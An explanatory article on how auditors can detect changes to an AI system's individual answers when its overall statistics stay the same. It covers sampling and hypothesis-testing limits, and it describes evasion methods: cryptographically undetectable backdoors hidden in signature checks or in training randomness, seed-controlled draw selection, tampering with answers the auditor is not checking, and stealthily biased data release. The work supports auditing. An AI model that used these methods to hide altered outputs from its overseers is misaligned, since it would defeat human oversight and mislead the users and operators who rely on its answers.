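# Detecting changes to an AI system's individual answers when its overall output statistics stay the same

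## What it means to change single answers while the totals stay the same

A deployed AI system takes in cases, such as loan applications, X-rays or typed questions, and returns an answer to each. Its operator usually monitors it through totals, such as the share of applications it approves, its accuracy on a set of test questions, or the proportion of replies that users rate well. Totals are easy to collect and reveal many faults. But very different answers to individual cases can produce the same total, so a system can start to answer particular people differently while the operator's figures stay the same.

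Most organisations rely on others to build and run such a system. They buy data, pay a contractor to train the model, rent computers to run it, and let it read web pages written by strangers. Each of these parties has some opportunity to alter answers. *Interference* here means any change to the system's answers that its responsible operator or user did not authorise. For example, a hosting company that secretly runs a cheaper model is interfering even if nobody ends up worse off. An *auditor* is anyone who tries to find out whether interference has happened, from a regulator to a customer running a script.

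### How a model arrives at one answer

For each input $x$, the model gives every possible answer $y$ a probability, written $p(y|x)$. In a deterministic system, one answer has probability 1 and all others have 0, so the same application always gets the same decision. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, spreads the probability across many answers. It produces text in *tokens*, which *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes as words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token a raw score, or logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

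The software picks each token using random-looking numbers, which an algorithm usually computes from a starting number called a *seed*. Anyone who holds the seed can compute the same numbers, as Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi explain in *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026). Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to check that a hosting company has run a model correctly. The seed yields one noise value for every token in the vocabulary. The software multiplies each noise value by a setting called the *temperature*, adds the product to that token's logit, and returns the token with the highest sum. At a temperature of zero, the noise has no effect and the token with the highest logit is always chosen. At higher temperatures, less likely tokens are chosen more often. The logits, temperature and seed together determine the answer.

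An auditor who asks whether "the output" has changed may therefore have any of three things in mind. One is the *aggregate output distribution*, which is how often each answer occurs over a whole population of inputs. If input $x$ turns up with probability $P(x)$, then answer $y$ has the overall frequency

$$Q(y) = \sum_x P(x)\,p(y|x).$$

Another quantity is $p(y|x)$ for one particular input, such as how likely the system is to approve this applicant or to answer yes to this question. There is also the answer that one user got on one occasion. The term *single-input behaviour* covers both the probabilities for one input and the answer returned. Summing over inputs loses information, since many different sets of $p(y|x)$ give the same $Q(y)$. Drawing a single answer also loses information, since that answer is consistent with many values of $p(y|x)$.

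### Three ways to change answers under a steady total

*Rare-input change* alters answers only on inputs so uncommon that the totals barely move. If those inputs make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all traffic, no answer's overall frequency can change by more than $\varepsilon$, because the answers to all other inputs stay the same. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, chance variation is far larger. In batches of 10,000 ordinary applicants, an approval rate of 30% typically varies by about half a percentage point by chance, which is several thousand times $\varepsilon$. The change in the true approval rate is therefore too small to measure.

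Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate this with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on a small set of held-out applications, which measures accuracy well enough, but random spot checks will miss odd behaviour on inputs that are rare among the bank's customers. The firm could plant a *backdoor*, a mechanism that changes the answer when the input carries a secret feature (the *trigger*), and sell the trigger to people who want a loan. The changed answers stay rare only while few applicants buy the trigger; if many did, the approval rate would rise. For some constructions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that the bank could not find the backdoor even if it searched harder.

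*Offsetting change* can affect common inputs as well as rare ones. The interference alters some answers one way and others the opposite way, so the changes cancel in the sum and $Q(y)$ can stay exactly the same for every $y$.

Such cancellation also happens without malicious intent. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy, which stores its numbers at lower precision to save memory. In 145 of them, the copy and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Across the 145, the median share of questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a 198-question test, 17.17% of answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% went from wrong to right. Singh cautions that exact ties are more likely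 on short tests and that the model in this case came from an older, noisier batch, so the median is the better guide. Rewording the questions has a similar effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), overall accuracy typically moved by 5 points or less, often because newly wrong and newly right answers cancelled out.

An unchanged score is poor evidence that the individual answers are unchanged. Ordinary compression can flip several answers in a hundred, so an auditor needs to know how many flips legitimate maintenance causes before treating flipped answers as strong evidence of interference.

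*Draw selection* keeps the model's probabilities the same but controls which random draw each user receives. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question to which the model answers yes with probability one half, and without tampering 507 of them would have received a yes. Someone who controls the seeds could keep the total at 507 but choose which people get a yes. The count and $p(y|x)$ would be unchanged, and the model could easily have given each reply, but chance would no longer determine who got which answer. This can't happen in a deterministic system, because it has only one possible answer to each input.

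A disclosed and authorised technique related to draw selection is already in commercial use. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a watermark that Anthropic puts into the text of its Claude models. A secret key and the few preceding words, rather than an arbitrary random number generator, determine which of several acceptable words comes next. This is not interference, because Anthropic is the responsible operator and chose and announced the scheme, but it shows that a key can steer the draws in a mass-market product without readers noticing. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), such a scheme aims to give each token exactly its original probability when averaged over the seed. The guarantee holds only on average, because the next word is not random for one known key and one known text. Anthropic states that its watermark does not identify users.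 Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could trace text by giving each customer a separate key, and that no outside test could distinguish that arrangement from a single shared key.

### A loan system with a steady approval rate

Consider a deterministic loan system that receives 10,000 applications and approves 3,000. An outside party alters it so that 50 people whom it would have approved get a refusal, and 50 whom it would have refused get an approval. The auditor holds a *reference model*, meaning a trusted copy of the system, and sets its decisions beside those of the deployed one:

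| | Deployed system approves | Deployed system refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model approves | 2,950 | 50 | 3,000 |
| Reference model refuses | 50 | 6,950 | 7,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

The approval rate depends only on the bottom row, which matches the right-hand column, so the rate is 30% both before and after. The comparison has no sampling error, so measuring the rate more precisely would not reveal that 100 people, 1% of the total, have a different decision.

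Rerunning the same 10,000 applications on the reference model reveals all 100 altered answers. Since the system is deterministic, even one mismatch proves that the two copies differ. A sample of the applications also works if it is large enough to include some of the altered 1%.

The auditor still has to look at the mismatches themselves rather than their balance. McNemar's test, which is commonly used to compare two systems on the same cases, checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. If 50 answers change in each direction, it detects no difference. Singh got the same null result when a third of the answers had flipped, and it was correct because the flips balanced.

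Other checks can detect some versions of the swap but not others. Suppose the 50 new refusals all fall in one district with 500 applicants and the new approvals fall elsewhere. If that district's approval rate started at the 30% average, it drops to 20%, and an auditor who breaks the totals down by district will probably notice. If the interference swaps people within each district, the district rates stay the same. Repayment records might reveal the swap, but only after months or years, and only if the wrongly approved borrowers default more often than the people they displaced.

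### When honest reruns disagree

Few live systems are as consistent as this one. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same input, run 1,000 times through one large language model with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs. Computers round off when they add, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the chip and how busy the server is. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, so a single mismatched answer is weak evidence that the system has been changed.

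The auditor instead needs a *hypothesis test*. The auditor assumes that nothing is wrong, calculates how surprising the observed data would be under that assumption, and raises an alarm if the surprise passes a threshold. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, the assumption is that the provider followed the agreed specification and that its outputs differ from the auditor's recomputation only because of harmless numerical noise. A *two-sample test* compares two sets of outputs to assess whether both came from the same distribution. In the loan example, the sets need to contain pairs of application and decision for the swap to show up, because the pooled decisions would look identical before and after it.

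Three numbers describe how good a test is. The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest cases the test wrongly flags. Its *power* is the share of dishonest cases it catches, for a given kind of interference and a given amount of data. A laxer threshold raises both. The *AUC* (also AUROC) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen dishonest case a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the test does no better than chance.

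When few answers have been altered, even a low false-positive rate can produce as many false alarms as there are altered answers. A test that checked each loan decision separately with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 99 of the 9,900 unaltered decisions, roughly equal to the 100 that were altered.

### Who could interfere, and where

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy, sorts attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. The same approach works for outside parties.

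| Outside party | Where it acts | What it could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Training data | What the model learns to answer on chosen inputs |
| Contracted trainer | The training run | The same, with much finer control |
| Hosting company | The running service | The model, its instructions, its settings, the seeds |
| Intermediary | The network path between user and host | The question on its way in, the answer on its way out, or which model receives the question |
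| Hardware supplier | The machine that does the arithmetic | The computed scores or the random values |
| Author of web content | Pages that the system retrieves while it answers | Answers to whatever questions lead to those pages |

An intruder or the maintainer of a shared software library can take the place of any of them. Prabhu and colleagues describe how an attacker could compromise the library that supplies random numbers during training and plant a backdoor that preserves the model's overall accuracy.

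The parties can make different kinds of change. A data supplier can target rare inputs but cannot practise draw selection, because it does not control the seeds once the model is running. A hosting company can attempt all three kinds. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to catch stolen model weights leaving a data centre inside ordinary replies. The paper treats control of the seeds as the limit of its method, because a party that can pick seeds can send signals while every token's probability stays in the normal range. The method therefore has to assume that the random values come from a source the adversary cannot influence.

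### What the auditor can see

Auditors differ just as widely in what they can examine.

- With answers only, usually called *black-box access*, the auditor can send inputs and read replies. Repeating an input many times gives an estimate of $p(y|x)$ for that input, but not for inputs that the auditor never thought to send.
- Token probabilities give $p(y|x)$ directly, without the repeats. They cannot expose draw selection, which leaves the probabilities as they were.
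- Seeds, together with a reference model, let the auditor check whether a returned answer is the one that the seed dictates (this is *replay*). If the interfering party chose the seed, the answer will pass.
- Weights, the numbers that training produces, give *white-box access*. The auditor can run the model on any input in private, though a file of weights is no proof that the live service is using it.
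- Logs record what real users asked and received, including the rare inputs. Their worth depends on who wrote them.

Published schemes group these items differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts logs as grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to things like sampling probabilities and puts logs in a separate "outside-the-box" class. The specific item is therefore a safer guide than the access label. *Frontier AI Auditing* also reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced systems often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

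The value of extra access depends on whether "output" means single answers or an average. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input. A detector that received only the query and the yes or no did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal layers added more. For an average, measured as the gap between two groups' mean predictions, more queries helped more than deeper access. With the larger detectors, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. These were toy models with five numbers as input, and the detector had no trusted copy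 of the model to rerun. The loan auditor has such a copy, so if the system is deterministic, the auditor can detect changed answers from the applications and the decisions alone.

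## What statistics can show about single answers

In the loan example, rerunning every application exposed every altered decision. A busy service gives too many answers to rerun them all, so its auditor has to rerun a sample. The sample size needed depends on how rare the altered answers are and on whether the auditor can identify an altered answer from that answer alone.

### The chance of meeting an altered answer

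Suppose that interference has changed a share $p$ of all answers and that the auditor picks $n$ answers at random. Each pick misses the altered answers with probability $1-p$. All $n$ picks miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of meeting at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$, the share of answers that are altered, is 1%, an auditor needs 459 checks for a 99% chance of finding at least one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives 460, and 12,460 for an auditor who wants to find 100 altered answers before acting. The larger number suits systems where rerunning an unaltered answer sometimes gives a different result.

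| Altered share of answers | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The formula does not depend on the total number of answers. If 1% of the answers are altered, 459 checks are enough for a bank with 10,000 applications and for a service with ten billion answers. It also makes no difference whether the altered answers cluster in one district or on one afternoon, as long as every answer has the same chance of selection. If 459 checks find no altered answers, the auditor can say with 99% confidence that the altered share is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

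Very rare changes are hard to detect by checking a random sample of answers. Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day, ten of them altered, and an auditor checks a random 1%, or 100,000 answers. The auditor misses each altered answer with probability 0.99, so the chance of finding at least one in a day is $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. Over thirty days, 300 answers are altered and the chance rises to 95%. The auditor still expects to find only three of the 300, and all of them have already reached users. To have a 99% chance of finding one within a single day, the auditor would have to check about 37% of all answers. If only one answer is ever altered, a 1% check has a 99% chance of missing it.

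These numbers all hold only if each check can determine whether someone altered that answer. If the checks wrongly flag even one unaltered answer in a million, 100,000 checks a day produce about three false alarms in thirty days, as many as the number of altered answers the auditor expects to find.

### The cost when one answer settles nothing

For a language model without a known seed, the assumption usually fails. Suppose the reference model answers yes to a question with probability 30%, and interference has raised this to 40% on the deployed system. Both systems often give either answer, and a single yes is only a third more likely to come from the altered system than from the reference model. The auditor therefore has to ask the question many times and count the answers.

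The usual planning formula sets the false-positive rate at 5%, counting deviations in either direction, and the power at 80%. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations of the normal curve. The number of repeats is then

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.3\times 0.7}+0.84\sqrt{0.4\times 0.6}}{0.4-0.3}\right)^2 \approx 172.$$

Because the formula divides by the gap between the two probabilities and then squares the result, a gap ten times smaller requires roughly a hundred times as many repeats. Telling 30% from 31% takes about 16,600 repeats. The figure of 172 applies only if the auditor knows the reference probability exactly. An auditor who has to estimate it by sampling the reference model needs about 356 repeats on each system.

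Testing one prompt takes 172 repeats, so testing a million prompts takes 172 million queries. At a 5% false-positive rate, those tests would produce about 50,000 false alarms if the service is honest. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Dividing 5% by a million raises the threshold for each prompt from 1.96 to about 5.45 standard deviations. Each prompt then needs roughly 850 repeats, for a total of about 850 million queries.

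Correcting for a million tests therefore raises the number of queries per prompt only fivefold, and most of the total comes from having a million prompts. An auditor could reduce the total to about 215 million queries by giving every prompt 172 repeats and then retesting the 50,000 or so that fail with 850 fresh ones. However, an altered prompt would have to fail both tests, so the chance of catching it would fall from 80% to 64%. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) studies how to reach very low error rates efficiently for questions with many possible answers. It shows that running an ordinary test many times and combining the verdicts wastes samples, and it gives a test that needs the fewest possible, up to a constant factor.

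### Testing a whole distribution at once

An auditor can find which prompts have changed by testing them one by one. Checking only whether the overall pattern of prompts and answers still matches the reference takes less testing. Statisticians call this check *identity testing*. The tester knows a reference distribution over $k$ possible outcomes, receives samples from an unknown one, and has to decide whether the two are equal or at least a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes.

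The number of samples required is of order $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$. Paninski proved this in 2008 for a reference that makes all outcomes equally likely, and Valiant and Valiant proved it in 2014 for any known reference. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves the same bound by a different method.

*Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (2009) explains the square root with an example that compares a distribution spread evenly over $k$ outcomes with one spread evenly over a random half of them. Until an outcome repeats, samples from the two look the same. Only repeats distinguish them, because they come sooner when there are fewer outcomes. Repeats first become common at around $\sqrt{k}$ samples, for the same reason that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

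For a million pairs of prompt and answer and a distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 100,000 samples, ignoring a constant factor. Testing each prompt separately would take thousands of times as many. If both distributions are unknown, the corresponding formula in *A New Approach* gives about 215,000 samples from each distribution.

However, the test can show that the output distribution has changed but not which answers changed, and $\varepsilon$ weights each change by how much traffic it affects. Altering ten answers in ten million shifts the distribution by at most two parts in a million. To detect changes that small, the worst-case formula gives a sample size of about 250 trillion, which the service in the earlier example would take tens of thousands of years to produce. Checks that can verify individual answers had a 95% chance of encountering the same interference within a month.

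Free text adds another difficulty because the number of possible replies has no practical limit. Valiant and Valiant's result helps because it gives the number of samples a test needs as an explicit function of the reference distribution, as *Instance Optimal Learning* (2015) describes. The test needs fewer samples when a few outcomes carry most of the probability. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) notes that most theory covers finite lists of outcomes and that strings of unlimited length have received very little attention.

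### Why totals cannot reveal an offsetting change

The changes such a test can detect depend on what the auditor counts as an outcome. If the auditor records only the answers, an offsetting change leaves their distribution $Q(y)$ the same, so the test's power equals its false-positive rate. A test with a 5% false-positive rate flags both the altered and unaltered systems 5% of the time, however many answers the auditor collects.

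Testing pairs of input and answer, as in the loan example, removes this obstacle if both systems receive the same mix of inputs. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) extends the idea to different mixes. If the auditor knows how much more common each input is in one mix than in the other, they can reweight the data and run an ordinary two-sample test on the pairs.

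Auditors often don't know whether the two sets of inputs come from the same distribution. For example, a bank might compare this month's decisions by the deployed system with last year's decisions by the reference model. The pairs of applications and decisions may differ only because different people applied. The bank then has to check whether $p(y|x)$ matches the reference for every $x$, regardless of the mix of applicants in each period.

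### Why no test can cover every honest system

This question is a case of testing *conditional independence*. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no information about the other. In the audit, the two quantities are the decision and the label of the system that made it (deployed or reference), and the third is the application. The decision and the label are conditionally independent given the application if $p(y|x)$ is the same for both systems. On any application where $p(y|x)$ differs, the decision gives some information about which system made it.

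Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit on such tests. If the inputs vary continuously, as exact incomes do, and the test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% in every possible honest case, then its power is at most 5% in every dishonest case, however blatant. An alarm that ignored the data and went off at random 5% of the time would do as well. Shah and Peters note that their theorem covers comparing two conditional distributions. Lee and colleagues proved that version directly because the original proof treats the system label as random, while an auditor usually fixes in advance how many answers to take from each system.

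The proof relies on digits too fine to matter. Suppose that in a dishonest pair of systems, the deployed system approves 90% of applicants at every income and the reference approves 30%. In an honest pair, both systems approve 90% of applicants if the twelfth decimal place of their income is even, and 30% if it is odd. By coincidence, nearly all the applicants in the honest pair's deployed log have an even digit there, and nearly all those in its reference log have an odd one. The two honest systems treat any given application identically, yet their logs look the same as the dishonest pair's down to the eleventh decimal place. A test that flags the dishonest pair will therefore flag the honest pair too, which violates its guarantee on false positives. If the test examines the twelfth decimal place, the proof can use a later one.

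No bank uses such a rule, which limits what the theorem means in practice. The theorem shows that an auditor cannot guarantee a low false-positive rate for every conceivable honest system and still have a useful test. It does not show that interference is undetectable. A useful test with a low false-positive rate requires some assumption about honest systems or some control over the data.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) extends most of the theorem from continuous numbers to discrete inputs, such as text. It shows that the difficulty of testing depends on how often the same input occurs more than once in the data. If repeats are very unlikely, testing is hard or impossible for discrete inputs too. A million prompts drawn evenly from a trillion possibilities contain an average of 0.5 repeated pairs, and long prompts written by real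 users have far more than a trillion possibilities.

*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) examines tests with a weaker guarantee. Many practical tests guarantee only that, for each honest case, the false-positive rate eventually settles at 5% or less as the data grow. The amount of data needed is unspecified and can vary without limit from case to case. Earlier papers had claimed that some tests of this kind would eventually catch every dishonest case. Sutherland proved that no such test exists for continuous inputs, because any test with this guarantee has long-run power arbitrarily close to 5% in some dishonest cases.

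The same paper also has a positive result. Sutherland constructed a test that meets the weaker guarantee, detects every dishonest case with probability above 5% in the long run, and almost surely catches any difference above a size the auditor chooses. The test is less useful to an auditor who has to accuse a company on the basis of one finite log than to a researcher with unlimited data, because the auditor cannot know whether the false-positive rate has settled yet.

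He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, studied a popular family of conditional independence tests and found that false positives came largely from errors in estimating how the tested quantities depend on the conditioning variable. Hidden dependence of the kind in Shah and Peters's proof did not seem to explain the tests' frequent failures. In an audit, the conditioning variable is the input, so an auditor who estimates the reference model's behaviour from old logs, instead of running the model, risks mistaking estimation errors for interference.

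### What restores the power of a test

Repeated identical inputs remove the difficulty most directly. If the same prompt appears many times in both logs, the auditor can compare the answers to that prompt alone, then combine the results across prompts. Sutherland proves that, for discrete inputs, there is a test that has a guaranteed false-positive rate at every sample size and is almost sure to reach the right verdict once the relevant prompts have recurred often enough.

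Canonne, Kane and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how much data this takes. Their test for yes-or-no answers estimates a squared difference for each input, and the estimate needs at least four samples from that input. Inputs with fewer than four contribute nothing. With $N$ distinct inputs and a distance of $\varepsilon$ from the nearest honest case, the number of samples is of order

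$$\max\left(\frac{N^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^2},\ \min\left(\frac{N^{7/8}}{\varepsilon},\ \frac{N^{6/7}}{\varepsilon^{8/7}}\right)\right),$$

and no test can do better by more than a constant factor. For a million inputs and a distance of 0.1, this comes to about 1.8 million samples. An identity test on the same million inputs, against a reference whose probabilities and input mix the auditor knows, needs of the order of 140,000. Knowing the reference is worth more than a tenfold increase in data.

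**Smoothness** is the assumption that similar inputs get similar answers. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar should have almost the same chance of a loan, so the auditor can group similar applicants and treat them as near-repeats. In *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) proved how large a difference must be for a test to find it under several versions of this assumption, and gave tests that can find differences of that size.

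Kim and colleagues analysed a trade-off in how wide to make the groups. Wide groups mix applicants who deserve different treatment, which creates false positives, while narrow groups contain too few people to show a difference. Collecting more data can make false positives worse if the groups stay equally wide, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect legitimate differences within each group.

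Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for incomes but a doubtful one for prompts, since rewording a question can change a language model's answer. The assumption is also weakest for the interference an auditor has most reason to fear, such as a backdoor that responds to one exact phrase. Such a backdoor changes the answer to a single input but not to its neighbours, so a test that averages over neighbours will include mostly unaltered answers.

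In **paired reruns**, the auditor runs the reference model on every input that the deployed system received. If the systems are deterministic, comparing their answers shows whether any have changed. If answers are random, the auditor can still run a test with an exact false-positive rate, because the two answers to each input are interchangeable when both systems have the same $p(y|x)$. The auditor computes some measure of difference between the systems, then recomputes it many times after randomly swapping the answers within pairs. The test flags a change if the original value is larger than about 95% of the values from the swapped data.

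This works for any honest system, including the strange rule about decimal places. It doesn't conflict with Shah and Peters's theorem, because they exclude the case where the tester knows one of the conditional distributions, and a reference model supplies one.

However, a test with a guaranteed false-positive rate may still have too little power to detect a change. Suppose every prompt occurs only once and the reference system answers yes to each with probability 50%. Interference raises this to 60% for half the prompts and lowers it to 40% for the rest, using a secret rule with no visible pattern to decide which prompts go which way. The deployed system's answers then look just like fair coin flips. To find the change, the auditor has to repeat the same prompt, with hundreds of repeats per prompt.

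Some tests, such as the generalised covariance measure that Shah and Peters propose, miss offsetting changes even though they take the input into account. To use this measure, an auditor predicts both the answer and the system label from the input, multiplies the two prediction errors together, and averages the products over all the data. If both systems receive the same mix of inputs, extra approvals on some inputs cancel missing approvals on others, and the average is zero. Shah and Peters state that their test can have power only when this average is not zero. Canonne and colleagues avoid the problem by squaring the difference for each input before adding, since squares cannot cancel.

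### Who draws the sample

The formula $1-(1-p)^n$ holds only if the party under audit cannot predict which answers the auditor will check or change their chance of being selected. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* treats this as a basic condition. A hosting company that knows which answers the auditor will rerun can leave those unchanged and alter any of the others. If it altered 1% of all answers, the formula would still give a 99% chance of detection after 459 checks, but the true chance would be zero.

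The sample also has to represent the answers users receive. If the auditor writes the test prompts, $p$ is the altered share of answers to those prompts, which may be zero for a backdoor with a secret trigger. Sampling from real traffic avoids this, but only if the record of that traffic is complete and shows what users received.

Under these conditions, even a small sample can deter an adversary. The same paper compares random checks to the panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates could not tell when a guard was watching. If users or operators have lasting identities and stand to lose a lot, a modest chance of detection may be enough to keep them honest. The paper acknowledges that deterrence fails if the adversary can get everything it wants in one action.

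*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows how an audited party can mislead an auditor when it supplies the data. In the paper's example, a decision-maker treats two groups unequally and publishes a subset of its past decisions as evidence of fairness. Every published decision is genuine, but the decision-maker chooses the subset so that both groups have similar approval rates and the applicants still look like a random sample.

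In a synthetic loan example from Fukuchi and colleagues, incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants in one group need an income above 0.5, while those in the other need only 0.3, so the approval rates are 50% and 70%. The decision-maker publishes 200 of its 1,000 decisions. The auditor has the incomes and groups of 200 other applicants, drawn independently, but not the decisions on them. A crude way for the decision-maker to deceive the auditor is to fill a quota for each combination of group and decision. This distorts the distribution of incomes within each group, which a two-sample test can often detect. Fukuchi and colleagues instead choose the subset that meets the quotas while staying as close as possible to the full data.

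With the published approval rate set at 60%, the gap between the groups fell from 20 percentage points to less than 10. The auditor's two-sample tests, which compared incomes overall and within each group, flagged the subset about 5% of the time. That was also their false-positive rate, so the tests gave essentially no evidence of the deception, even though the auditor knew income was the only feature that mattered.

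The method also worked on real data. From 4,000 records of COMPAS, a system that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, it selected 2,000 that showed a much smaller gap between black and white defendants. With suitable quotas, the selected records were no further from the auditor's own 1,278 records than an honest random subset was, by the distance measure that Fukuchi and colleagues used. They got similar results with a classifier trained on census data. Both results depend on that one measure, because the formal tests they tried on data with several features were too weak to use. Their mathematical guarantee also covers only one kind of test.

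In all these experiments, the auditor could check whether the applicants looked typical but saw only the decisions the decision-maker chose to publish. Independent access to decisions makes detection much more likely. In the synthetic loan example, an auditor who could obtain the system's decisions on the 200 applicants already in hand would find the 20-point gap in more than 80% of audits, at the same 5% false-positive rate.

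## Cryptographic proofs that some planted changes cannot be found

An auditor who can query the system directly does not have to rely on decisions that the audited party picked, and one with white-box access can also read every weight. Either auditor may still miss a planted change. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, a contracted trainer can plant one kind of backdoor that no amount of querying will find, and another that stays hidden from an auditor who reads the weights. Both proofs concern rare-input change in classifiers such as the bank's loan system.

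### What "undetectable" means

The definitions start from an honest training procedure, which turns data into a classifier $h$ that answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). A backdoor is a pair of algorithms. One of them replaces the honest procedure and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. The other takes any input $x$ and the key, and returns a slightly different input $x'$ with

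$$\|x-x'\|\le\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x),$$

where $\gamma$ limits how far the input may move. In the loan example, the change might affect only the last digits of the requested amount. The key works on any application, so the trainer does not have to decide in advance whose answer to change.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a security parameter that the attacker can raise by using longer keys. The *advantage* of a test is the gap between its power and its false-positive rate. For an undetectable backdoor, every efficient test's advantage must shrink faster than any fixed power of $1/n$.

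Undetectability can be black-box or white-box, depending on the test's access to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for tests that measure only averages, such as the expected error over a population. A backdoor can meet this weaker standard by leaving those averages unchanged.

These definitions restrict the attacker too. Accuracy is easy to measure, so the backdoored classifier has to be about as accurate as an honestly trained one. Inputs that set off the backdoor must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary traffic.

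*Non-replicability* is a separate property. Suppose an observer has the model and can ask the key holder for triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples give the observer essentially no help in producing a new pair of nearby inputs with opposite answers. The definition compares observers with and without the examples because many classifiers without backdoors already have such pairs, known as *adversarial examples*, and an outsider may be able to find them.

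### Why finding one difference would mean forging a signature

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The owner of a signature scheme signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. In the backdoored model, a signature check runs alongside the ordinary classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The check overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

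Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version with a secret checksum of $n$ bits. An input chosen without knowledge of the secret passes with probability $2^{-n}$. If $n$ is 256, an auditor would need more than $10^{77}$ test inputs to have a good chance of finding one that passes. But anyone who reads the weights can learn the checksum and use it. A signature check avoids this problem because the model contains only the public key, which is enough to verify signatures but not to create them.

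The original and backdoored models agree on every input without a valid signature, so any input on which they differ must contain one. An auditor who could efficiently find such an input could therefore forge a signature without the secret key. That is infeasible if *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography already assumes that they do.

The argument holds however the auditor picks test inputs, even if each one depends on the answers to earlier ones. Querying a trusted copy of the original model alongside the deployed one doesn't help either. Both models will get the same score on an accuracy test unless a test input happens to contain a valid signature, and the chance of that is negligible.

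Reading the weights doesn't help the auditor find an input on which the outputs differ either, but it may reveal the signature check. The proof that the change is undetectable therefore covers only black-box access, where the auditor can query the model but not read its weights. An auditor who recognises the check can reject the model, or use the public key inside it to search the logs for inputs that carried valid signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep. A network that shallow might go unnoticed inside a large model, but they don't prove that it would.

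This backdoor is also non-replicable, since a secure signature scheme prevents forgery even by someone who has seen many valid signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can modify any network so that further training by the client does not remove its backdoor. The modified network contains three copies of the original and returns the majority answer. A small change to any single weight can affect at most one copy, so it never changes the output. *Gradient descent*, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how the output responds to small changes in it, so it leaves this network's weights unchanged. A client who tried further training might well find the lack of change suspicious.

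### Tampering only with the training randomness

The white-box result requires a backdoor that leaves no recognisable component in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for *random Fourier features*, a method in which the software draws the first layer of weights at random and never trains it. Each feature is a cosine wave across the space of inputs, and training only sets how much each feature contributes to the final answer. An honestly trained model of this type already contains many random numbers, so the trainer can hide a secret among them.

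The dishonest trainer draws those numbers from a distribution that looks like the usual bell curve but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Moving an input a set distance in that direction shifts every cosine wave by almost exactly half a period, plus some whole number of periods. A half-period shift reverses the sign of a cosine, so every feature changes sign and the answer reverses. The trainer otherwise follows the agreed procedure, using the client's own data.

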